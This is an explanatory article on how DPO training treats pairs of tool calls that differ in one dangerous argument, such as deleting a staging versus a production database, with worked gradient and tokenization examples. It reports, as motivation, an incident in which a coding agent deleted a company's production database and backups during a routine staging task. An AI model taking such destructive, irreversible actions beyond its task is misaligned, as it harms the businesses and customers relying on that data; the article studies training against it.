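# Preference pairs of tool calls that differ in one dangerous argument: where the training gradient cancels and where it acts

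## What is a preference pair that differs in one dangerous argument?

Developers increasingly run language models as agents, with software that lets them search files, query databases or operate a company's servers. An agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured requests that name a function and supply its arguments. Developers can teach a model which calls to make by training it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or program has marked as better. Two tool calls in a pair can be identical except for one argument, and that argument can determine whether the call cleans up a test server or deletes a business's records. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used method for training on preference pairs. Its effect on two calls this similar depends on which tokens they share and on the text that precedes each token.

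### Tool calls as tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the program running the model picks one token and appends it. The model generates tool calls the same way. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model generates tokens until it has emitted a call, an external system executes the call and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there.

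In an example from Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to the company's Transformers software library, a user asks for the temperature in Paris. The model responds with an opening tag, a record in JSON (a text format for named values), a closing tag and a marker that ends the turn. The record contains the function name `get_current_temperature`, the location "Paris, France" and the unit "celsius". The model has only written a request for the call, and the developer is responsible for running it. The training loss is therefore computed on strings of tokens, whether the call is safe or dangerous.

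The order of those tokens varies between formats. In the Paris example, the arguments come first and the function's name comes last, but many other formats put the name first. Because the model generates tokens from left to right, the format determines which ones it generates before and after an argument.

A probability for every token also gives a probability for the whole response, namely the product of the individual ones. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and training code works with the sum:

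$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The $t$-th token of the response is $y_t$, and the response tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. Its log-probability, in natural logarithms, is −0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223, or about −1.02.

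Each term in the sum is conditional on everything before it, so the word `true` can be nearly certain in one call and uncertain in another, even in the same position.

### Two calls, one argument apart

*DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for its DPO software, illustrates the data format with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". For tool use, the developer adds a list of the available tools, and the two responses contain tool calls.

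Real datasets already include pairs that differ in a single argument. In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) assembled about 4.5 million tool-calling pairs by matching correct calls with the mistakes of small language models. In one pair, both calls ask for the price of Bitcoin and differ only in the currency, which is `"usd"` in the chosen call and `"USD"` in the rejected call. A case-sensitive service would refuse `"USD"`. In another pair, a Portuguese weather service has just reported "Lisbon" as unknown. The chosen call tries `"Lisboa"`, the rejected call repeats `"Lisbon"`, and both then continue with `"days": 1`. Neither mistake is dangerous, but the second pair has the structure that matters here, with identical text before and after the value that differs.

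Now put something dangerous in the slot. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old test database. The chosen call and the rejected call are:

```
{"name": "delete_database", "arguments": {"environment": "staging", "confirm": true}}
{"name": "delete_database", "arguments": {"environment": "production", "confirm": true}}
```

A staging environment is a copy of a system that engineers use for testing, and the production environment is the one that customers depend on. Each call ends with an end-of-turn token. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, would split these lines differently, so the counts here are simplified to 20 tokens before the argument's value, 1 for the value and 8 after it, or 29 per call.

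| Zone | Positions | Text | Same token in both calls? | Same text before it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 1–20 | from the opening brace to the quotation mark before the value | yes | yes |
| Argument | 21 | `staging` or `production` | no | yes |
| Shared suffix | 22–29 | closing quotation mark, `"confirm": true`, closing braces, end-of-turn token | yes | no |

Position 21 is the divergence point, the first position at which the calls differ. The tokens in the shared suffix are identical, like those in the shared prefix, but the model predicts them from a different context in each call, because one call already contains "staging" and the other "production". A model might give `true` a probability of 0.95 after "staging" and 0.6 after "production".

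The zones also depend on the format. If the calls put the function's name at the end, as in the Paris example, `delete_database` would be in the shared suffix, and the model would fill in the environment before naming the function.

### Why anyone would build such a pair

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its volume-level backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had started a routine task in the staging environment. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Developers train models to avoid this kind of accident. OpenAI's system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex lists avoiding data-destructive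 actions among the model's safety mitigations.

Examples to train on are hard to find. In the standard recipe, set out in the paper that introduced DPO, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the developer samples two responses from the model for each prompt and asks people which is better. This works when the model's responses vary in quality, but it works badly when the behavior to avoid is very rare. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures from internal simulations, where destructive behavior occurred at a rate of 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. If the rate is a share of runs, even at the higher figure a developer would need more than five million runs to collect a thousand failures, and those failures would be scattered over many tools and situations.

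Pötzsch and colleagues dealt with the shortage of errors by using weak models, with 350 million to about 3 billion parameters, which often get arguments wrong. But they wanted formatting errors and wrong values in general. Someone who wants a specific dangerous argument in the rejected call, such as the production database, can write it in directly.

Others have built rejected responses by editing good ones. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is about extracting structured records from clinical messages and scientific text. One of its four kinds of edit replaces a single label in a correct JSON record with a wrong but permissible one and changes nothing else. The researchers drew 60% of their pairs from confusions their own model had shown on held-out data and 40% from ambiguities experts had noted, because they believed a model learns most from rejected responses that are plausible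 mistakes. By that standard, "production" is a better value for the rejected call than a nonsense word. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which studies the safety of models that handle images, used Gemini 3.0 Pro to corrupt good tool traces, producing 18,654 pairs. Its edits, such as omitting a necessary tool or fabricating a tool's output, are coarser than a change to one argument. Neither project trained on a harmless and a catastrophic call one word apart, so their results apply to such pairs only by analogy.

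A developer might write the rejected call by hand because such calls are rare, and keep it close to the chosen call to control what the model learns. Suppose the rejected call deleted the production database through a different function, with the arguments in another order and a cheerful sentence in front. DPO would then push against all of those features together, and the model could reduce the loss by avoiding cheerful sentences. In a minimal pair, the two calls differ only in the environment. The label is also more trustworthy, because a developer who swaps "staging" for "production" under a prompt about a test database knows which call is wrong. Pötzsch and colleagues, by contrast, tested only whether a rejected call differed from a reference call, and they acknowledge that some of their rejected calls may be valid alternatives.

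Which call is preferred also depends on the prompt. If the user had asked to delete the retired production database, the labels would be reversed. If "production" always appears in the rejected call, the model could learn to avoid the word regardless of the request.

### The DPO loss

DPO grew out of an older two-stage procedure. Developers first fitted a reward model, a network that scores responses, to human comparisons. They then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, the frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip the separate reward model, because the best policy for any reward $r$ satisfies

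$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ is a normalizing constant that is impractical to compute. They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both responses and vanishes from the difference.

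What remains is the margin. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ it is

$$M_\theta = \left[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)\right] - \left[\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

Each bracket measures how much log-probability a response has gained since training began, and the margin is the chosen response's gain minus the rejected response's gain. The DPO loss for one pair is

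$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta M_\theta)$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. The reference model is usually nothing exotic. For *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a project that trained a tool-using agent on 1,150 preference pairs, the researchers froze a copy of the checkpoint they had just finished fine-tuning. Hugging Face's trainer also uses the starting model unless the developer supplies another, and sets $\beta$ to 0.1 by default.

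Differentiating the loss shows what a single pair does to the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(-\beta M_\theta) \, \nabla_\theta M_\theta$$

The reference model has no trainable parameters, so the margin's gradient, $\nabla_\theta M_\theta$, is just the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected one's. A step of gradient descent moves against the loss gradient and therefore follows this difference. The reference model affects the update only through the pair weight, $\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)$, which scales it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

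Some numbers help. Before the first update the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and the pair weight is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 10 brings the weight down to 0.27 and a margin of 30 brings it down to 0.05. A margin of 10 is already a large change: the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000. With $\beta = 0.5$ the weight would reach 0.05 at a margin of only 6, which is one way to see why a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference. (Training logs can confuse matters here, since the "reward margin" in Hugging Face's logs is $\beta$ times the margin as defined above.)

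The starting weight is 0.5 whether the model would pick "production" half the time or once in five thousand attempts, because the margin measures only change since the start of training, not how likely the dangerous call was to begin with.

The margin also doesn't determine how the probability of each call changes. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about a family of losses that includes DPO. A margin of 10 can mean that the safe call gained 4 and the dangerous call lost 6, that the safe call lost 5 and the dangerous call lost 15, or that both became more likely and the safe call gained more.

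The first 20 tokens of the two deletion calls are identical and follow the same text, so they cancel when the loss subtracts one call's log-probability from the other's. The eight tokens after the argument are also identical, but the model predicts them from different text. Do they still affect training, and if so, in which direction? The calls may also differ in length. A real tokenizer might split "production" into two tokens and keep "staging" as one, so that the rejected call has 30 tokens and the chosen call 29. Does that matter, particularly for losses that divide each log-probability by the number of tokens? A developer can also remove selected tokens from the loss by hand, with a token mask. If subtraction already removes the first 20 tokens, would a mask change anything?

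## Why does the shared prefix drop out of the DPO loss?

The shared prefix adds the same amount to both calls' log-probabilities, and DPO subtracts one log-probability from the other. To follow this term by term, write each deletion call as three strings of tokens. Let $p$ be the 20 tokens of the shared prefix, $a^+$ and $a^-$ the values `staging` and `production`, and $s$ the eight tokens of the shared suffix. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so it splits into three parts:

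$$\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(p \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid x, p) + \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, p, a^+)$$

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(p \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid x, p) + \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, p, a^-)$$

The first term is the same in both lines because the model works from left to right, so the token at position 21 can't affect its predictions at positions 1 to 20. The last terms differ because the suffix follows a different value in each call.

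Subtracting the second line from the first removes $\log \pi_\theta(p \mid x)$. The reference model's log-probabilities split the same way and lose the same term. Now write $G(u \mid c) = \log \pi_\theta(u \mid c) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u \mid c)$ for the gain of a string $u$ in context $c$. The margin becomes

$$M_\theta = \left[G(a^+ \mid x,p) - G(a^- \mid x,p)\right] + \left[G(s \mid x,p,a^+) - G(s \mid x,p,a^-)\right]$$

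The prefix is still in this formula, but only to the right of the bar, as context.

Suppose that partway through training the prefix has gained 0.3. In the chosen call, `staging` has gained 0.8 and the suffix has lost 0.05. In the rejected call, `production` has lost 1.1 and the suffix has gained 0.02. The margin is (0.3 + 0.8 − 0.05) − (0.3 − 1.1 + 0.02), or 1.83. If the prefix had instead lost 5 through training on other data, making it about 150 times less likely, both brackets would be 5.3 lower and the margin would still be 1.83.

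For the gradient to vanish as well, the two prefix terms have to be equal as functions of the parameters. Equal values at one moment aren't enough. Before the first update the margin of every pair is 0, for instance, and yet its gradient isn't zero, which is why training can start at all. The prefix terms pass this stricter test, since they are the same expression in $\theta$ and stay equal wherever the parameters move. What remains of the gradient is

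$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^+ s \mid x, p) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^- s \mid x, p)\right]$$

The pair weight also has no prefix term, so the prefix's probability affects neither the direction nor the size of the update.

At position 5, the software computes an upward push from the chosen call and a downward push from the rejected one. The two pushes are equal in size and act on the same weights through the same computation, so they add up to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual description of DPO, in which every token gets a gradient that pushes chosen tokens up and rejected tokens down. That description is correct for each call separately, before the two gradients are added.

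The two calls also form a tree, in which the shared prefix splits into two endings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tree Training* that when an objective is a weighted sum over the paths through such a tree, each token's weight is the sum of the weights of the paths that contain it. They wrote about supervised and reinforcement learning, but the DPO margin is also a weighted sum over paths, with weight +1 on the chosen path and −1 on the rejected one. Every token in the prefix is on both paths, so its weight is 0.

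Fodeh and colleagues state the result for JSON outputs in an appendix to the TAB-PO paper. They define $t_0$ as the first position where the two token sequences differ, or where one of them ends, and note that all gradient terms before $t_0$ cancel exactly. They regard this as a weakness because, if the fine-tuned model assigns low probability to a field name before $t_0$, DPO provides no direct signal to correct it. Their method adds a separate loss term partly for that reason. Two years earlier, Yuan and colleagues had proved a related theorem: in a simplified model where every position has its own adjustable distribution, one DPO step leaves the probabilities of the prefix tokens unchanged to first order.

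### The prefix as part of the prompt

The cancellation implies something stronger about what the pair trains. Take the same two calls, but move the prefix into the prompt, so that the prompt is $(x, p)$ and the responses are $a^+ s$ and $a^- s$. The margin of this new pair is

$$M'_\theta = G(a^+ s \mid x,p) - G(a^- s \mid x,p)$$

Each full call's gain is $G(p \mid x)$ plus the corresponding term here, so $M_\theta = M'_\theta$ for every value of $\theta$. The DPO loss depends on the parameters only through the margin, so the two losses and their gradients are equal. If two training runs start from the same model and go through the same pairs in the same order, one with full calls and one with the prefixes moved into the prompts, their first updates are identical. They therefore have the same parameters at the second update, and so on to the end. This also holds for optimizers that keep running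 averages of past gradients, because the averages match too.

However the dataset is laid out, training on the deletion calls works as if the prompt ended in the middle of the tool call, just after the quotation mark that opens the environment's value. One response continues with `staging` and the other with `production`.

The pair therefore doesn't compare deleting a database with asking the user first, because both calls name `delete_database` before they differ. A developer who wants the model to ask before calling that function needs a pair that diverges earlier. The pair's loss also doesn't depend on how likely the model is to write the prefix. It would be the same whether the model wrote the prefix in nine runs out of ten or one in a million, as long as the model's probabilities after the prefix were the same.

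The boundary can move in the other direction as well. DPO software normally counts only the response's tokens, but if it counted the prompt's tokens too, they would cancel just as the shared prefix does. (The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation is a separate matter: it cancels for any pair with the same prompt, even one whose responses have no token in common.)

Moving the prefix from the response into the prompt can push the prompt past its length limit, even if the prefix fit in the response. EasyDeL, an open-source training library, limits the prompt to 256 tokens and the whole sequence to 512 by default.

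### What exact cancellation requires

The algebra assumes that the software evaluates the same function for the prefix in both calls, with the same tokens, context, network and weight in the loss. Each of these conditions can fail in an ordinary training run.

Truncation can change the context. Hugging Face's trainer limits each sequence to 1,024 tokens by default, and a developer can choose whether to keep the start or the end of longer sequences. If the developer keeps the end, the software cuts each sequence separately, and the rejected call is one token longer than the chosen call, then the rejected sequence loses one more token from the start of the prompt. The model predicts the two prefixes from slightly different text, so their terms only nearly cancel. Keeping the start, which is the default, avoids this but has a worse risk for agents, whose prompts often include long tool lists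 and transcripts. If the cut falls before the divergence point, the two sequences become identical, so the margin is 0 at every step and the pair has no gradient.

Dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, can keep the shared prefix from cancelling exactly. If the software draws separate selections for the two calls, it computes the prefix with two slightly different networks. The token `delete_database` might have a log-probability of −0.9 in one and −1.1 in the other, which leaves 0.2 in the margin and a remainder in the gradient. The remainder varies randomly from step to step, so it acts mostly as noise. EasyDeL turns dropout off by default.

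*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the DPO margin into token-level gains and notes that DPO multiplies each of them by the same $\beta$. The prefix gradient would still cancel if weights varied from token to token, as long as each prefix token had the same weight in both calls. For example, a loss could count function names double in both. If a loss instead halved the weight of every token in the rejected call, half of the chosen call's prefix gradient would remain and push the prefix's probability up. Some alternatives to DPO do weight the two calls differently, and so does dividing by length when the calls have different numbers of tokens.

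Even with all this in order, rounding can leave small differences between the prefix terms. Models commonly train in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant decimal digits, and the same calculation can round differently when the software arranges a batch differently. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, are more sensitive because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to another subnetwork. Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared *PrefixFlow*, a system for processing shared text once during reinforcement learning, with ordinary training and found agreement within bfloat16's tolerance. For mixture-of-experts models, they replayed recorded routing choices. Rounding errors are a reason to check that prefix terms nearly cancel in a real run, rather than to expect exact zeros.

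### Where the calls first differ

Identical tokens always spell identical text, but the same text can be split into different tokens. The divergence point can therefore come before the first character that differs, but never after it.

DPO can train different choices from the same pair, depending on the tokenizer. For example, two calls to a refund tool might differ only in the amount, which is 100 in one and 1000 in the other. If the tokenizer has a single token for each number, the shared prefix ends before the amount, and the model chooses between two whole amounts. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the shared prefix includes `1`, `0` and `0`, and the model chooses between adding another zero and ending the number.

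A more awkward problem arises when the two calls are tokenized differently. A model can generate text as one sequence of tokens, while a tokenizer given the finished text would split it another way. Wang and colleagues list this mismatch, known as retokenization drift, among the reasons that an agent's recorded tokens don't always line up from one turn to the next. Suppose the chosen call keeps the tokens the model generated, which split the function name into `delete` and `_database`, while the developer makes the rejected call by editing the text and tokenizing it again, which gives `delete_` and `database`. The token sequences now diverge inside the function name, so DPO would raise the probability of one tokenization of `delete_database` and lower that of the other, which has nothing to do with safety. Tokenizing both finished texts in the same way prevents this. The trainer described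 in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* takes text and tokenizes each input with the model's own tokenizer. Whitespace and argument order also need to match, because two programs can write the same JSON record differently.

Sometimes the dangerous value is a shortened form of the safe one. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear an application's temporary files, and the pair is:

```
{"name": "delete_directory", "arguments": {"path": "/srv/app/tmp"}}
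{"name": "delete_directory", "arguments": {"path": "/srv/app"}}
```

The first call deletes the temporary files and the second deletes the application. With a plausible tokenization, the calls line up like this:

| | Chosen call | Rejected call |
|---|---|---|
| End of the shared prefix | `/srv`, `/app` | `/srv`, `/app` |
| Divergence point | `/tmp` | `"` |
| Next token | `"` | `}}` |

The safe path, `/srv/app/tmp`, begins with the entire dangerous path, `/srv/app`, so the dangerous path is all in the shared prefix. DPO therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of any token in `/srv/app`. The calls first differ after it, where the safe call continues with `/tmp` and the dangerous call closes the quotation mark, so the dangerous decision is to end the string. DPO lowers the probability of a closing quotation mark at that point and raises the probability of `/tmp`.

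JSON makes this case tractable because the model has to generate a closing quotation mark to end a string, so there is always a token at which to compare stopping with continuing. If the tokenizer merges the mark with the braces after it, the comparison happens at the merged token. The refund example with single digits is reversed, since the safe call ends the number and the dangerous one continues it.

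None of this is visible in the dataset's text, but a developer can find the divergence point by printing both lists of token IDs and looking for the first mismatch.

### Processing the shared text once

Ordinary DPO software runs the model once on the prompt and chosen response and once on the prompt and rejected response, so it processes the tokens they share twice. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, instead put the prompt and both responses into one sequence. Their attention mask, which controls which earlier tokens each token can draw on, stops the rejected response from drawing on the chosen one. They also number the positions so that each response appears to follow the prompt directly. This gives the same log-probabilities as two separate sequences.

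On six preference datasets, this made training 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast without affecting convergence. Packing several examples into each sequence increased the speedup to 1.3 to 1.6 times on most of them. The speedup was largest when the shared prompts were long relative to the responses and the sequences were long overall. Without packing, training was 1.47 times as fast on Tulu-Helpsteer, which has prompts about six times as long as its responses and a median length of 775 tokens. It was only 1.12 times as fast on TLDR, a summarization dataset with an even higher ratio but a median length of 416 tokens.

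The kind of mask they used is older than their paper. *CuBridge* (2026), a paper on generating code for attention computations, credits it to a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues and describes it as common in DPO and reward modeling.

Wang and Hegde shared only the prompt, but since a shared prefix can move into the prompt, the same software can share it too. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on where the shared tokens are. If running time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the ideal speedup is

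$$\frac{2(P + c)}{P + 2c}$$

where $P$ is the number of shared tokens and $c$ is the number of tokens in each response after them. For the deletion calls behind a prompt of 2,000 tokens, sharing the prompt gives an ideal speedup of 1.97, and sharing the 20 prefix tokens as well raises it to 1.99. That is hardly worth programming. Now suppose the prompt has 200 tokens and both responses begin with the same 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the call. Sharing the prompt alone gives 1.05, while sharing the reasoning too gives 1.99.

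The savings can exceed a factor of 2 in reinforcement learning, where many responses share one prompt. *Prefix Grouper* (2025) applies the idea to GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them. Li and colleagues trained 1.9 times as fast overall on a task with long retrieved documents. Wang and colleagues report speedups of up to 6.2 times for agent transcripts that branch repeatedly.

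A single copy of the prefix also helps DPO because both calls then use the same computation for it, so separate dropout patterns and rounding can no longer make the results differ. Once the prefix counts as part of the prompt, the software doesn't need its log-probabilities. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explicitly sets the shared prefix's terms to zero, which doesn't change the margin of a summed DPO loss.

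The software still has to backpropagate through the prefix, though, because the model uses its internal representations of earlier tokens to predict later ones. Li and colleagues explain that even a loss on later tokens alone sends gradients back into the computation of the prefix. In the deletion calls, the prefix's own prediction terms drop out, but gradients from the terms for `staging` and `production` still reach the model's weights through the 20 tokens before them.

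## What does the update change at the argument, and in the text before it?

At position 21, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, including `staging` and `production`. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. Training on a pair that contains only two values therefore also changes the probability of values in neither call, such as `prod` or `live`.

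### Safe, dangerous and unlisted values

The calculation is simplest if training adjusts the logits at position 21 directly, instead of through the network's weights. Let $a$ be the safe token, $b$ the dangerous token and $p(v)$ the model's probability for token $v$ at this position. The gradient of $\log p(v)$ with respect to the logits is $e_v - p$, where $e_v$ has a 1 for token $v$ and a 0 for every other token, and $p$ is the list of all the probabilities. Both calls have the same text before position 21, so the same $p$ appears in both gradients and cancels:

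$$(e_a - p) - (e_b - p) = e_a - e_b$$

One training step raises the safe token's logit by an amount $\kappa$, lowers the dangerous token's logit by $\kappa$ and leaves all the other logits alone. Here $\kappa = \eta\beta\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)$, the learning rate $\eta$ times $\beta$ times the pair weight. To first order, meaning for a small step, the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta \log p(a) \approx \kappa\,[1 - p(a) + p(b)]$$

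$$\Delta \log p(b) \approx \kappa\,[-1 - p(a) + p(b)]$$

$$\Delta \log p(v) \approx \kappa\,[p(b) - p(a)] \quad \text{for any other token } v$$

Yuan and colleagues derive the formula for the safe token in an appendix. (The theorem in their main text prints it with the signs of the two probabilities reversed.) Two examples, in units of $\kappa$:

| | Model leans toward `production` | Model already prefers `staging` |
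|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | safe 0.3, dangerous 0.6 | safe 0.9, dangerous 0.001 |
| Change for the safe token | +1.3 | +0.10 |
| Change for the dangerous token | −0.7 | −1.90 |
| Change for any other token | +0.3 | −0.90 |

In this simplified model, the safe token (`staging`) never loses probability and the dangerous token (`production`) never gains any, but the other tokens can do either. They gain when `production` is more likely than `staging`, because `production` then loses more probability than `staging` gains, and the difference is spread over the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Some of those tokens may be just as dangerous, such as `prod`, which on many systems would name the same environment as `production`.

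When the model already prefers `staging`, `production` has almost no probability left to lose, so the probability that `staging` gains comes from values outside the pair, even though nobody labeled them as wrong. This is useful for `prod`, but undesirable for `test` if the service accepts `test` as another name for the staging environment.

Over many steps, the unlisted values gain probability only temporarily. Their combined probability peaks when `staging` and `production` are equally likely, returns to its starting value when the two have swapped probabilities, and keeps falling after that. If `staging` starts at 0.3 and `production` at 0.6, the combined probability of the unlisted values rises only from 0.1 to 0.105. If they start at 0.01 and 0.9, it rises from 0.09 to 0.32. At that peak, `staging` and `production` have contributed about 4.5 to the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair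 weight would still be about 0.39, so training would normally continue past the peak. A developer who stopped there would have a model more than three times as likely to write `prod` as before.

The tokenizer might also split `production` into `prod` and `uction`. Then `staging` competes with `prod` at the divergence point, and `uction` appears only in the rejected call. DPO lowers the probability of `uction` there and raises that of its alternatives, including the closing quotation mark that would complete the value `"prod"`. The effect is small if the model was nearly certain of `uction`. If the probabilities are 0.95 for `uction` and 0.05 for the quotation mark, the mark gains about 0.1 in the units of the table, while `prod` loses 0.7 or more in both examples.

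### From free logits to a real network

A real network has no separate logits to adjust at each position. The same weights produce all of them, for every position and every prompt. Gradient descent on the DPO loss moves those weights by $\kappa \nabla_\theta M_\theta$, so for any token $u$ in any context $c$,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid c) \approx \kappa \left\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid c),\; \nabla_\theta M_\theta \right\rangle$$

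The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A token gains probability if the weight changes that would make it more likely also widen the margin. The token needn't be in either call, and the context can be a different prompt.

The same formula works for a whole call. Writing $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two calls' log-probabilities, Yuan and colleagues obtain

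$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \kappa \left( \|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle \right)$$

The margin grows by $\kappa \|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which can't be negative. But the update doesn't guarantee that the chosen call becomes more likely or the rejected call less likely. If the two gradients overlap enough, the chosen call becomes less likely, and the margin grows because the rejected call's log-probability falls further. The researchers often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which makes this outcome more likely.

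Problems at the divergence point come from tokens that the network represents in similar ways. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the network's internal state at that position. If training changes the internal state but not the output vectors, the state moves in the direction of the vector for `staging` minus the vector for `production`. This raises the logit of every token whose vector points along that direction.

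In a made-up example, the vectors are (−1, 2) for `staging`, (1, 2) for `production` and (−2, 2) for `dev`. The safe vector minus the dangerous one is (−2, 0), so the logits change by +2, −2 and +4. If the starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the log-probabilities change by −0.4, −4.4 and +1.6. The margin between `staging` and `production` improves by 4, but `staging` becomes less likely because probability moves to `dev`, which appeared in neither call.

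### When the chosen answer loses

In likelihood displacement, the chosen response's probability falls while the margin improves. Several groups had reported this before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied it in the simplest possible case, one prompt with two single-token answers. That case is the closest published match to what happens at the first token of an argument, although the answers were ordinary words.

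Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time, using ten prompts for each pair of answers. In every run, the preferred answer's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point in training. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the tokens that gained most included "No" and "Never".

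Their theory agrees with the toy example. Apart from a term common to all tokens, an unlisted token's gain is proportional to how well its output vector aligns with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part and leaves a difference that can point toward "Yes".

But displacement isn't inevitable. Yuan and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 to answer "Positive" rather than "Negative", or the reverse, depending on the sentiment of a message. With single-token answers, the chosen answer became more likely. They also proved that this must happen if only the output layer learns and the model starts out choosing among a set of equally likely tokens. Neither experiment shows whether `staging` would become more or less likely, which depends on the model and on the vectors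 of the values involved.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to an answer with the same meaning, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". In a tool call, a change in capitalization can cause an error, because a case-sensitive service that expects `"staging"` would reject `"Staging"`.

The same researchers then tested safety training. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two responses to each unsafe prompt, labeled refusals as preferred over compliance, and trained each model with DPO on its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The analogous mistake with tool calls would be to pair two acceptable arguments, or two dangerous ones, and rely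 on the margin to keep the model safe.

To find the harmful pairs, the researchers gave each pair a CHES score, which measures how similar the model's internal states are for the two responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict displacement in their tests. That is mildly reassuring for near-identical calls, but the tests used general collections of chat replies rather than pairs that differ by one word.

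The CHES score is of limited use here. It adds up the states from which the model predicts each token, and these states are the same for both calls at the point where they diverge. If two calls differ only in their last token, the score is 0 whether the rejected value is `production` or `banana`. Checking the probabilities directly is easier. One run of the model on the prompt and the shared prefix gives the probability of every next token, so a developer can track those of `staging`, `production` and `prod` during training.

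### Pushing down a call the model would hardly ever make

Handwritten rejected calls are often very unlikely under the model. Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that pushing down an already unlikely output can have a large side effect. The output has little probability to lose, but the gradient also raises the logits of the other tokens, especially those that are already likely. As a result, probability moves from nearly all the other tokens to the most likely one. They call this the squeezing effect, and it gets stronger as the rejected output becomes less likely.

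At the divergence point, the chosen call counteracts it. Suppose the model would most like to write `test`, with the starting probabilities below. The changes are again in units of $\kappa$, for logits trained directly:

| Token | Starting probability | Push down `production` alone | Train on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `staging` | 0.05 | −0.85 | +0.95 |
| `production` | 0.001 | −1.90 | −1.05 |
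| `test` | 0.949 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

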